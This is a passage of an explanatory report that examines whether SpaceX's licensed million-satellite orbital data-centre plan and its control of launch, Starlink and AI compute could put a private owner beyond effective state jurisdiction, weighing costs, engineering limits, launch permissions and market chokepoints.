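# Power through control of AI computing and access to space, and whether companies can escape national jurisdiction

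## What is claimed, and the companies and infrastructure involved

An orbital data centre is one or more satellites that carry computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI), run on sunlight and exchange data with each other and with Earth. Companies in the United States and China are working on them. The largest plan belongs to SpaceX, the American rocket company that Elon Musk runs, which in November 2026 obtained a US licence for up to one million such satellites. SpaceX also owns an AI developer, and the combination worries some writers on AI governance. Their argument has four premises:

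1. Control of large amounts of AI computing gives its owner great economic and political capability.
2. A large share of that computing may move to orbit.
3. One company, or a few, control access to orbit.
4. Governments cannot effectively control hardware there.

If all four hold, the argument goes, a private owner could hold power that no state can check.

Each premise can fail separately, with different consequences. If AI computing stays on the ground, its owner may still be very powerful, but the chips will sit in a building at a known address, on a power line that a government can cut. If dozens of firms and countries can launch cheaply, orbit might still fill up with hardware that is hard to reach, but no single owner would have most of it. If governments keep effective control of satellites, a dominant SpaceX would be a very large monopolist, which is a familiar kind of problem. If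 compute brings its owner money but little political leverage, the result would be a rich company with computers in orbit.

The conclusion also does not follow from the premises alone, because the fourth premise is about hardware and the conclusion is about its owner. SpaceX's executives, engineers, bank accounts and launch pads are all on Earth, so a government that cannot reach a satellite may still be able to pressure the people who command it. The conclusion follows only if that pressure would not work, or if the computing in orbit would make its owner strong enough to resist it.

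### Compute, and what an orbital data centre consists of

In AI, "compute" means the specialised chips that run AI systems and the data centres that house and power them. It is used for training and inference. Training builds a model by using chips to process enormous quantities of text, images or practice problems and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. For the most capable systems of the day, known as frontier AI, training uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and those chips must constantly exchange intermediate results. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question, write software or carry out a longer task. A single request needs comparatively few chips, and separate requests can run on machines that don't communicate with each other.

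The difference between training and inference matters in orbit because training relies more on fast links between machines, which are harder to build there than in a warehouse. It also matters for the claim about power, because someone with a great deal of compute can both train a model that nobody else has and run more copies of a model that everybody has. A company or ministry that rents its inference can lose access overnight.

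SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites would each measure 70 to 75 metres across when unfolded, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Each would have a rack of radiation-hardened chips in the middle and a large solar array generating 250 kilowatts at its peak. A smaller panel of 110 square metres would shed the heat by circulating liquid through double-sided radiators that stand edge-on to the Sun. Because space is a vacuum, with no air or water to carry heat away, all of it has to leave as radiation. Several scientists doubt that this can work affordably at the planned scale.

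Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan* reports that SpaceX has shown a design for its first computing satellite, AI1, with a computing payload of 120 kilowatts. Large data centres on the ground draw power on the scale of a gigawatt, or a million kilowatts. About 8,300 AI1 satellites would be needed to match one gigawatt of computing. A million would provide 120 gigawatts, which is why people who accept the plan as stated also take the argument about private power seriously.

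Orbit is attractive for its sunlight. A solar panel in the right orbit can be up to eight times as productive as one on Earth, according to Google's description of its own project, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025). Some Starmind satellites would fly in near-polar orbits that keep them in almost continuous sunlight, and others would fly in orbits inclined 30 degrees to the equator.

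Computing satellites need a way to receive questions and send back answers. SpaceX's design would use lasers to carry traffic within the new constellation and across to Starlink, its existing broadband network, according to a notice by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026), which licenses American satellites' use of radio. Starlink would then send the traffic to the ground. Anyone who used Starmind would therefore also depend on Starlink, which belongs to the same company.

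### Jurisdiction and practical control

Talk of computers "beyond the reach of the law" conflates two different things, and the rest of the subject is hard to follow without separating them.

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority, which lawyers divide into authority to prescribe (make rules), adjudicate (decide cases) and enforce (compel compliance). If a Swiss driver speeds through a French village, France's speed limit binds her even though she is a foreigner. A French court can hear the case and fine her, and French police can pull her over or hold the car until she pays.

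Suppose she gets home before anyone stops her. The limit still applied to her, and the court can fine her, but French officers cannot go into Geneva to collect the money. They have to get Swiss help, wait until she comes back, or find property she owns in France, such as a flat in Lyon. A state can often make rules and judge cases that reach beyond its border, but it mostly cannot enforce them there unless the other state agrees.

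Practical control is the ability to stop, seize or redirect something, whether or not the law allows it. A manufacturer that can disable a car's engine over a mobile network has practical control of the car but no jurisdiction over it, and the same is true of a thief with the spare key. The French police have authority over a car in France, but they have no practical control of it if it is faster than theirs.

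A satellite operator's engineers can shut the satellite down by sending a command, but officials cannot physically reach it to enforce a warrant. This does not settle which country's law binds the operator, or what a court could do to a company whose engineers refused to send the command. The claim that orbital hardware escapes the law could mean that no law applies to it or that the law applies but cannot be enforced, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

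### SpaceX, xAI and the Starmind licence

SpaceX builds and launches rockets and operates Starlink, which had just over 11,000 satellites in space in late November 2026. xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, develops the Grok family of AI models and built large data centres around Memphis, near the Tennessee–Mississippi border. SpaceX filed for its million satellites on 30 January 2026 (SatNews, *SpaceX Files FCC Application for Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center*, 2026), when the two companies were still separate, and bought xAI in February. The purchase put rockets, a satellite network, data centres on the ground and a frontier AI developer in one company, so almost any discussion of this argument becomes a discussion of SpaceX.

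SpaceX listed its shares on the stock market in June 2026. The listing brought in outside shareholders and made the company subject to the disclosure duties of American securities law, but Musk kept voting control.

The application asked for orbits between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up and presented the system as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that harnesses the whole energy output of its star, according to Advanced Television's *FCC welcomes Musk’s 1m satellite plan* (2026). The FCC opened it for comment within a week, and the agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, publicly welcomed it. In March, SpaceX answered its critics in *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) with a more practical argument, that demand for AI computing is surging and that sunlight and radiative cooling can help to meet it.

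Amazon's satellite subsidiary Kuiper Systems, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all petitioned the FCC to refuse the application. Concerns about collisions, failed disposal of dead satellites and casualties from falling debris were prominent in the proceeding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*. Amazon, which has a competing network to protect, also called the plan a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan". The astronomers objected that satellites of this size would be extremely bright in the night sky. These complaints are serious, but none is about who would control the computing. The Secure World Foundation, a space-policy organisation, came closer to that issue in May when it argued that applications on this scale raise new questions of governance and that the FCC should not handle them as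 routine licensing (*SWF publishes three FCC filings addressing recent applications for orbital data centers*, 2026).

The FCC approved the constellation on 25 November 2026, in an order numbered DA 26-1273. The order covers up to one million satellites at altitudes between 500 and about 1,002 kilometres, a much narrower band than SpaceX had requested. The main terms appear in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). SpaceX must have:

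- its first satellite in service by 25 November 2033;
- 100,000 in operation by 25 November 2035;
- 500,000 by 25 November 2038;
- the full million by 25 November 2040.

If SpaceX did only the minimum, it would have to add half a million satellites in the last two years, or more than 680 a day. About 17,000 satellites of all kinds now operate in orbit. IBTimes UK reports that missing a deadline would invalidate the authorisation, while TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* reports that it could. The licence runs for 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working, so if the first launch came at the deadline, the licence would last until about 2048.

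The approval is also incomplete, because the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres. To go higher, SpaceX must file a further application with a final debris plan. It has committed to releasing satellites at low altitude and checking that they work before raising them.

The FCC's authority over a satellite comes through the satellite's radio, but Starmind is designed to work by laser. SpaceX told the agency that no satellites would transmit by radio in normal operation. According to TechRadar, the radio permission covers backup links, which let the operator track and command a satellite when its laser fails. An American regulator could therefore grant or withhold permission for a million satellites because of a radio channel that SpaceX hopes hardly ever to use. This narrow basis also limited what the FCC considered. It found that the system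 "serves the public interest" but set aside environmental objections as outside its authority, according to KIOS's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers*.

The plan is partly an attempt to escape local regulation. New Atlas describes the move to orbit as a way around local zoning and permitting battles, which have slowed data centres on the ground. But SpaceX still spent ten months asking a federal agency for permission, which counts against any claim that the company already operates outside American jurisdiction. It is weaker evidence that the government can control the company in practice, since a company can apply for a licence today and still ignore its terms in 2040.

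### What is flying, and what is only planned

SpaceX has put no Starmind satellite into service. The hardware already in orbit, from other developers, is small.

In October 2026 Google launched the first prototype of Project Suncatcher, which it had announced in November 2025. The satellite, built with the imaging company Planet Labs, carries four of Google's own AI chips and solar arrays rated at around one kilowatt, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space*. That is less than a hundredth of the computing power planned for a single AI1. Google wants to test how well the chips withstand launch, radiation and extreme temperatures, and it describes the project as research rather than a data centre. Two more satellites, due in 2027, will test laser links between spacecraft. The planned final design has clusters of 81 satellites flying within a radius of one kilometre, close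 enough for lasers to carry the large amounts of data that big AI jobs send between chips.

Starcloud, an American start-up, put one satellite with a data-centre-grade Nvidia chip into orbit in November 2025 and aims to launch its second spacecraft in 2027. Blue Origin, the rocket company Jeff Bezos founded, has applied to the FCC for an orbital data centre constellation, which is still only a proposal. In China, the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first twelve of a planned 2,800 satellites for the Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025. Their main use is to process satellite data in orbit instead of sending it down raw. Tom's Hardware reports that China launched a separate satellite, Supercomputing-1, in September 2026.

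AI chips of several designs are in orbit under the flags of at least two countries, but no customer on the ground depends on them yet. Google has no rockets of its own, and its prototype went up as one of 130 payloads on a shared SpaceX flight.

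## How much AI computing could move to orbit, and when

Launch costs will mostly determine whether today's handful of test satellites grows into a large share of the world's AI computing. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, compares a gigawatt of computing on the ground with a gigawatt in orbit, item by item. Forethought concluded in May that orbit could compete on cost within three to five years if Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, stays on schedule, but that orbital data centres probably won't make up a meaningful share of computing before 2030.

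### The cost of a gigawatt

On Earth, an operator buys chips, a power supply, cooling equipment, land and a building, then pays every year for energy, staff, maintenance and taxes. In orbit, the operator buys chips, solar panels, radiators, a satellite body and a launch, then pays almost nothing except to replace hardware that fails. Forethought compared the two sets of costs over five years, roughly the working life of a Starlink satellite. It spread the cost of buildings and power equipment on Earth over 20 years, since these outlast several generations of chips.

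Five-year cost of one gigawatt in billions of dollars, from Forethought; the last column is the total minus the chips:

| Scenario | Total | Chips and other computing hardware | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | 37.6 | 25.6 | 12.0 |
| Ground, own solar power with gas backup | 36.8 | 25.6 | 11.2 |
| Ground, own power with full battery backup | 42.5 | 25.6 | 16.9 |
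| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | 48.2 | 25.6 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | 35.0 | 25.6 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | 30.3 | 25.6 | 4.7 |

Chips cost the same in every row because Forethought assumed that both operators would buy the same commercial hardware and about as many replacements. Their costs therefore differ only in the last column, which is only a third of the total at a grid-connected site.

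That assumption matters a lot. At $100 per kilogram, orbit has a $2.6 billion advantage over the grid-connected site, or about a tenth of what the chips cost. If chips for use in space cost 10% more than ordinary ones, that advantage would disappear. Nvidia and SpaceX are already designing hardware for orbit. Their Kyber Galaxy system, described in Anews' *Nvidia, SpaceX unveil AI computing system for orbital data centers* (2026), fits 72 of Nvidia's AI processors into a smaller rack that can withstand radiation and recover from radiation-induced errors.

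The three orbital scenarios differ in hardware as well as launch cost. Forethought assumed servers 17% lighter than terrestrial ones in the $100 case and 54% lighter in the $50 case, and also changed the cooling. Some of the fall from $48.2 billion to $30.3 billion therefore comes from lighter hardware.

Forethought estimates that a solar panel in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant, yields three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. It also needs no batteries for the night. At a launch cost of about $250 per kilogram, solar power in orbit costs the same as round-the-clock off-grid power on Earth. At about $50 per kilogram, it is cheaper than any source available on the ground.

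Sceptics reply that electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $35–60 billion to build and uses about $0.6 billion of energy a year, so free electricity would save only $3 billion over five years. But the same breakdown includes $14–18 billion for electrical infrastructure, much of which an orbital operator would not need. Developers in parts of the United States can also wait five years for a grid connection. At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, an orbital data centre would cost 28% more than a grid-connected site, and a company that urgently needs computing might pay that to get it sooner. However, orbit would also have to be faster than the alternatives on the ground, and xAI got its Memphis site running in 122 days by generating its own power.

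### Reusing Starship

Reaching low orbit costs about $1,500 per kilogram today. Every favourable figure above relies on Starship, which is still in testing. SpaceX wants to catch both of its stages, the Super Heavy booster and the Ship upper stage, in the mechanical arms of a launch tower and fly them again.

Forethought assumed that a complete Starship costs $90 million to build, of which the booster accounts for $60 million. If both stages fly ten times, each flight carries $9 million of that cost. Another $5 million for operations and refurbishment makes $14 million, and dividing by a payload of 150 tonnes gives $93 per kilogram. The same method gives these costs for other amounts of reuse:

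| Flights per booster | Flights per upper stage | Cost per flight | Payload | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95m | 200 t | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $41m | 180 t | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $14m | 150 t | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6m | 150 t | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9m | 150 t | $19 |

Most of the saving comes from the first ten flights. Ten seems plausible, since boosters of SpaceX's smaller Falcon rocket typically fly about 15 times and one has flown 33 times. But Falcon's upper stage flies only once, while Starship's has to survive repeated re-entry from orbit at more than 1,400°C without expensive repairs to its heat shield. The table shows the cost to SpaceX, which may charge customers a different price.

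Starship has made progress since Forethought published. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its fourteenth flight, although engine trouble ended that mission after three of its planned ten hours. On the next flight, in November, the upper stage released 26 Starlink satellites, circled the Earth 14 times and returned to Starbase, SpaceX's launch site in South Texas, where the tower caught it after 22.5 hours, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026). SpaceX lost the booster on the same flight after a low-fuel alarm cut short its return burn, IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* reports.

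SpaceX caught three boosters of an earlier version and flew two of them again, but *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* notes that it had not recovered any booster of the current version, and the November loss did not change that. It has also never flown an upper stage twice. The current Starship is therefore still in the top row of the table, although the November catch was a necessary step towards the third. Elon Musk thinks the recovered Ship could be ready to fly within weeks but concedes that near-immediate reuse remains unsolved, according to Soha's *Viral khoảnh khắc tỷ phú Elon Musk hóa 'Iron Man đời thực'* (2026). TuttoTech's *Starship Flight 16 potrebbe arrivare il 16 dicembre* (2026) reports that the next test will come no earlier than 16 December and may slip into 2027.

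### Heat, dead chips and slow links

Cooling is the objection that people raise most often, and it looks weaker once someone does the sums. Satellites can shed heat only by radiating it, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

$$P = \varepsilon \sigma A T^4$$

Here $A$ is the area, $T$ is the temperature in kelvin, $\varepsilon$ is the emissivity (how well the surface radiates, with 1 as the maximum) and $\sigma$ is a constant, $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Because temperature is raised to the fourth power, a slightly warmer radiator sheds a good deal more heat. Forethought calculated that a white panel radiating from both faces sheds 633 watts per square metre at 20°C and 866 at 40°C, after subtracting what it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth.

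The same formula gives a rough check on SpaceX's design. The design's 110-square-metre radiator would have to run at about 48°C to shed the heat of a 120-kilowatt computing payload. That is warm but possible, since Forethought puts the maximum practical coolant temperature at 40–60°C.

The radiators' weight is less certain. Those on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram, whereas Forethought expects 175 to 360 from carbon-fibre panels that nobody has flown at this scale. Heavier radiators would mostly add to the need for cheap launch. If radiators never improved on the Space Station's, cooling would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch cost of $250 per kilogram, but only $1.7 billion at $50.

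Broken chips are harder to deal with. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days in a cluster of 16,384 chips. A technician can replace a broken part on the ground, but not in orbit. Forethought assumed that 9% of the chips fail each year, which leaves $0.91^5$, or about 62%, working after five years. The panels and radiators that served the dead chips then go unused, so Forethought added 38% to the cost of launch and of all the hardware except the chips. The cost table above already includes this increase.

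Nobody knows the real failure rate in orbit. Satellites avoid dust and humidity but are exposed to radiation. Google tested its AI chip in a proton beam for its technical paper on Project Suncatcher, and both Forethought and van Berkel rely on the results. The chip's memory began to behave irregularly at a dose of 2,000 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation). A shielded chip would receive roughly 750 rad over five years at an altitude of around 550 kilometres. At 800 kilometres, the dose is 1,000 to 2,000 rad every year. Starmind's licence extends to about 1,002 kilometres, so satellites in the upper part of that band could receive 2,000 rad within a year or two.

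Slow links between satellites mainly affect training, because thousands of racks of chips have to average their results after every step. Van Berkel, of Eindhoven University of Technology, modelled 8,000 racks on the ground and 8,000 satellites with one rack's worth of computing each. He compared their bisection bandwidth, the amount of data per second that can pass from one half of the machines to the other. It is 28,800 terabytes per second on the ground, compared with 10 terabytes per second for satellites in a cubic formation with lasers as fast as Starlink's.

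In Van Berkel's model, the machines perform about 500,000 calculations for each byte that crosses between the two halves. A connection carrying ten terabytes per second therefore supports $5 \times 10^{18}$ calculations per second, while the system on the ground achieves $2 \times 10^{21}$, or 400 times as many. Van Berkel calls the model crude and says his figure for the cost increase, 100 times or more, is only a rough indication. He considers affordable frontier training in orbit "not credible" within two or three years, and thinks even ten years would be optimistic.

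The ten-year judgement is less certain than the short-term one because it depends on the laser links between satellites. Google's paper proposes links up to 100 times faster between satellites flying close together, which by the same arithmetic would cut the gap from 400 times to about four. That would still be a poor way to train a model, and van Berkel expects further losses because messages would have to pass through many satellites. Training this way would also require thousands of spacecraft to hold formation and keep tens of thousands of laser beams on target, whereas Google's design has 81 satellites.

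Inference avoids most of this if the whole model fits on one satellite, which van Berkel considers promising. Nvidia also presents Kyber Galaxy as a way to meet demand for inference. So if a lot of AI computing moves to orbit, for some years companies will most likely run models there but train them on the ground, in buildings that governments can reach.

### How much mass a gigawatt needs

Musk's estimates are far more favourable than the independent ones, largely because he assumes much lighter satellites. He has said that each tonne of satellite could carry 100 kilowatts of computing, which is 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, added up the mass of the solar panels, batteries, radiators and spacecraft and got 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. Forethought's launch scenarios imply about 41. Van Berkel calculates that a gigawatt would take some 50 Starship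 launches on Musk's figure. It would take about 270 on Forethought's.

Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, turned his figures into a budget. An orbital data centre makes economic sense only if

$$(L + B)\,m + C_{\text{link}} + C_{\text{ops}} \lesssim C_{\text{terr}}$$

where $L$ is the launch cost per kilogram, $B$ is the cost of building a kilogram of satellite and $m$ is the mass per kilowatt. The other terms are the costs per kilowatt of links to the ground, of operations and of equivalent infrastructure on Earth. If the infrastructure on Earth costs $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt and the satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launch and construction together can cost at most $250–1,000 per kilogram. A Falcon 9 launch alone costs between 3.4 and 13.5 times that.

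This doesn't contradict Forethought. With launch at $100 per kilogram, $150–900 would remain to build each kilogram of satellite. That budget is comfortable at the upper end but tight at the lower end, and it also has to cover ground links, idle time and failures. Turyshev finds two early uses more credible: processing data that satellites collect and adding some computing to communications networks. Competing with data centres on Earth for ordinary customers comes last, and only works if launch and construction are very cheap, the satellites last and stay busy, and the work needs little data from the ground.

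### Launches needed and launches allowed

Forethought sketched a slow and a fast path, and warned that it was especially unsure of both. In the slow path, SpaceX achieves rapid reuse only in mid-2030. By 2031 it has 18 Starships, each flying every six days, and their 1,095 launches put about 4 gigawatts into orbit that year. This is very little compared with the perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centres that forecasters expect on the ground by 2030. In the fast path, rapid reuse arrives by 2027 and SpaceX has at least 48 Starships by early 2028. Each flies about once a day, for a total of more than 10,000 launches a year, and up to 100 gigawatts is working in orbit by the end of 2030.

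The first step on the fast path was for Starship to deliver a new generation of Starlink satellites in 2026, which it has done. The remaining steps would require it to launch far more often. Starship has never flown more than five times in a year, according to Clubic's *Le projet géant d'Elon Musk*, and by early December it had flown four times in 2026. On that record, Forethought seems right to doubt that a meaningful share of AI computing will move to orbit before 2030. Forethought also forecasts that much or even most of the new computing built during the 2030s could be in orbit, but that depends on a launch rate that no rocket has come near.

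SpaceX also needs permission to fly that often. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American commercial launches, allows 25 Starship launches a year from Starbase, according to the FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026). Forethought gives a cap of 145, which appears to include 120 launches from two sites in Florida. The Florida launches are not yet licensed. SpaceX still needs a licence change for the 76 planned at Cape Canaveral, and the FAA plans a further environmental review of them, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Proposal*. The FAA finished its environmental review of the 44 planned at the Kennedy Space Center in January, but had published no Starship licence for Florida by 1 December, according to Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026).

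SpaceX has asked to raise the Starbase limit to 100 launches a year and later to 456. The FAA is taking comments until 7 December (Jspace News, *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan*, 2026). If SpaceX got everything it wants at all three sites, it could launch 576 times a year, about half of what even the slow path requires. *SpaceX wants to launch Starship more than 450 times per year* (Wall, 2026) reports that the company also plans a 12-pad complex in Louisiana and aims for more than 10,000 launches a year by 2030. Forethought thinks launch limits probably won't stop orbital computing, because the current US administration has ordered agencies to speed up approvals, though a later one could take a different view.

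SpaceX's plan for the full Starmind constellation far exceeds its launch permissions. If each of the million satellites provided 175 kilowatts of computing, somewhat more than the 120 planned for the first design, AI1, the constellation would provide 175 gigawatts. At about 270 launches per gigawatt, SpaceX would need roughly 47,000 launches, which would take more than 300 years at the permitted 145 a year.

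At that rate SpaceX would never finish, because each satellite lasts only about five years. After five years, every new satellite would replace one that had worn out, and the constellation would stop growing at about 2.7 gigawatts.

The assumed launch rate has to change. To maintain 175 gigawatts, SpaceX would have to replace 35 gigawatts a year, which takes about 9,500 launches, or 26 a day. This is close to Musk's target of 10,000 a year and about 65 times the 145 that Forethought treats as the cap. Lighter satellites would help a great deal but would not be enough by themselves, because even at Musk's figure of 50 launches per gigawatt, SpaceX would need 1,750 launches a year. Satellites that lasted ten years instead of five would halve that number, but their chips would be badly outdated for the second half of their lives.

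At that launch rate, and with the satellite weights Forethought assumes, about 1.4 million tonnes of worn-out satellites would burn up in the atmosphere every year. Van Berkel notes that in simulations by American government scientists, even 10,000 tonnes a year changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by about 1.5°C. SpaceX would also need 35 gigawatts of computing hardware a year, which at $25.6 billion per gigawatt would cost about $900 billion, however cheap launch became. Forethought expects that by the time Starship can fly often enough, the supply of chips may limit computing in orbit.

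## Who controls AI chips, data centres and rockets, and what that control allows

If chip supply comes to limit computing in orbit, chipmakers will have at least as much influence over it as the company with the rockets. How any of these companies can use that influence depends on whether it holds a chokepoint, which is an input that others need, few suppliers control and nobody can soon replace. The only bridge into a town is an example. Being the only supplier isn't enough if a competitor could soon open, as with a town's only bakery.

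### Why compute gives leverage

In 2024, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues explained in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why governments might influence AI more easily through hardware than through data or algorithms. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill buildings and use a lot of power. Chips are also excludable: a supplier can withhold them from a particular buyer, whereas anyone who obtains an algorithm can copy it. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

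Sastry and colleagues were writing about governments, and they warned that clumsy use of control over computing could itself centralise power. The same properties also help private owners. A cloud company knows how much computing each customer uses, can cap it and can end the contract, and the customer cannot keep a copy of the chips.

The leverage has since grown in one respect. Reasoning models, which arrived later in 2024, give better answers when they have more computing time for each question. SpaceX's prospectus for its stock-market listing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), includes this in its case to investors and claims that "the future of AI will be determined by the control of the physical stack". A developer that loses compute today has a worse product immediately, and its next model is delayed.

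How far an owner can exploit this control depends on what each side would lose if the owner refused to supply a customer. The owner has little leverage over a customer that has four other suppliers, or over one that provides most of the owner's revenue.

### Chips, data centres, rockets and satellite links

Chip design is close to being a chokepoint, because the big cloud companies other than Google rely mainly on Nvidia. Google holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and around three quarters of that comes from chips it designed. A rich customer can therefore escape dependence on Nvidia, but Google has been designing AI chips for more than a decade.

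Nvidia also depends on its customers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, notes that four or five buyers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Refusing to sell to one of them would lose Nvidia a lot of revenue and give the others a strong reason to design their own chips.

Chip manufacturing meets all three conditions more clearly. Nvidia and most of its competitors outside China order their most advanced chips from one company, TSMC, which makes most of them in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A new factory takes years to build and longer to run well, so a chip designer that lost its production slots at TSMC would have few alternatives.

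Ownership of data centres is less concentrated, but it is becoming more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate converts each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, based on its top speed at 8-bit arithmetic. It therefore measures potential capacity rather than useful work, and it misses some owners.

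The companies that own the hardware are often not the ones that use it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for five leading AI developers in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
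| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. They rent it from cloud companies, some of which sell competing models. A developer that lost one provider could still look for another, and could try to outbid smaller users, because much of the world's AI computing power doesn't go to the leading developers. Epoch AI thinks those developers may take a much larger share within a few years, which would leave less available to a developer that needed a new provider. For now, no single owner of data centres controls developers' access to computing power. The five largest would if they acted together, but they compete with each other for the same customers.

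SpaceX says that it has carried more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit every year since 2023. It also says that its Falcon 9 rocket made 165 flights in 2025, over half of all orbital launches. The 80% includes SpaceX's own Starlink satellites, so it measures neither the company's share of the launch market nor how much others depend on its rockets.

The US government's launch purchases are better evidence of dependence on SpaceX. In 2025, the company flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national-security missions and all five of NASA's crew and cargo flights to the International Space Station.

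AI developers do not yet depend on rockets, since all of their commercial computing is on the ground. Launch therefore does not meet the first condition for a chokepoint in AI, and will not until computing in orbit is good enough that a developer would be worse off without it. Launch does meet the other two conditions for anyone who wants several gigawatts of computing in orbit, because Forethought considers Starship the only near-term way to put it there.

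Starlink has a similar position in satellite communications. By SpaceX's count, its satellites made up about 75% of all active manoeuvrable satellites in March 2026, though that figure doesn't measure its share of traffic. In cities, fibre and mobile networks can be cheaper and carry more data. Ships, aircraft and remote sites have fewer alternatives, and operators of orbital data centres could be in the same position. SpaceX already sells laser terminals that let other companies' satellites send data to the ground using Starlink's spare capacity. A rival that relied on those terminals would depend on SpaceX for communications as well as launch. It could build its own ground stations instead, but it would need more hardware and have patchier coverage.

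### What SpaceX owns, and what it has to buy

SpaceX owns nearly everything that an orbital data centre needs, from rocket engines to Starlink, as well as about a gigawatt of computing on the ground, but it does not make the chips. It tells investors that it buys all its graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip) order by order, without long-term contracts, and that suppliers may favour other customers, including SpaceX's competitors. It also says that orbital computing at scale would take "significantly more" AI chips than it can now obtain.

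SpaceX plans to make chips through Terafab, a project with Intel and with Tesla, the carmaker that Musk also runs. The long-term goal is to produce one terawatt of computing hardware a year. SpaceX's prospectus cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that implies worldwide demand for AI computing of about 165 gigawatts in 2030. If it met its goal, Terafab would make about six times that amount every year. In June the project consisted of a framework agreement with Tesla. It had no timetable or budget for any specific factory, and neither Tesla nor Intel was obliged to stay in it.

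Musk controls SpaceX much more firmly than SpaceX controls its chip supply. Of the company's two main share classes, Class A, which it sold to the public, carries one vote per share, while Class B carries ten and elects a majority of the board. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a later version of the prospectus, puts Musk's share of the votes after the listing at about 82.4%, based on a price of $135 a share. The stock exchange's rules exempt a company under such control from having a majority of independent directors.

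Musk chooses SpaceX's board, whereas in many listed companies the board could dismiss a chief executive who turned away billions of dollars to hurt a competitor. Predictions that assume SpaceX will always take the most profitable course are therefore less reliable than they would be for most companies.

So far SpaceX has been willing to rent computing capacity to its competitors. In May 2026, Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok, agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at the Memphis sites for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Google agreed to rent roughly 110,000 more for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). At the full rates, the two contracts would bring in about $26 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025.

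The Anthropic contract gives each company leverage over the other. After the first three months, either can end it with 90 days' notice. Anthropic would find it hard to replace the GPUs in that time. Even if each were no better than an H100, together they would equal 27% of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX cites an industry benchmark of about two years to build a new 100-megawatt data centre, though it claims to have opened the first part of its second Memphis complex in 91 days. But if the contract ended, SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year, equal to 80% of its 2025 revenue, while paying for an expensive expansion. Its AI business earned $0.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and spent $7.7 billion on infrastructure.

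SpaceX points out that the arrangement lets it take the capacity back for its own projects if needed. The threat to the competitors renting that capacity is mild while Grok has fewer users than they do and their rent pays for the chips, but it would become more serious if Grok caught up.

### From rockets to AI

Economists use the word foreclosure for what a company does when it withholds an input in order to win a market that depends on it. Matthew Yglesias applied the idea to SpaceX shortly after the company announced its merger with xAI, in Slow Boring's *Don’t let Elon Musk monopolize space compute*. Spelled out, his argument has four steps:

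1. SpaceX keeps a large lead in launch.
2. Orbit becomes the best place to add computing.
3. SpaceX reserves its rockets for its own AI business, or gives that business better terms.
4. Other AI developers cannot get enough computing, and fall behind.

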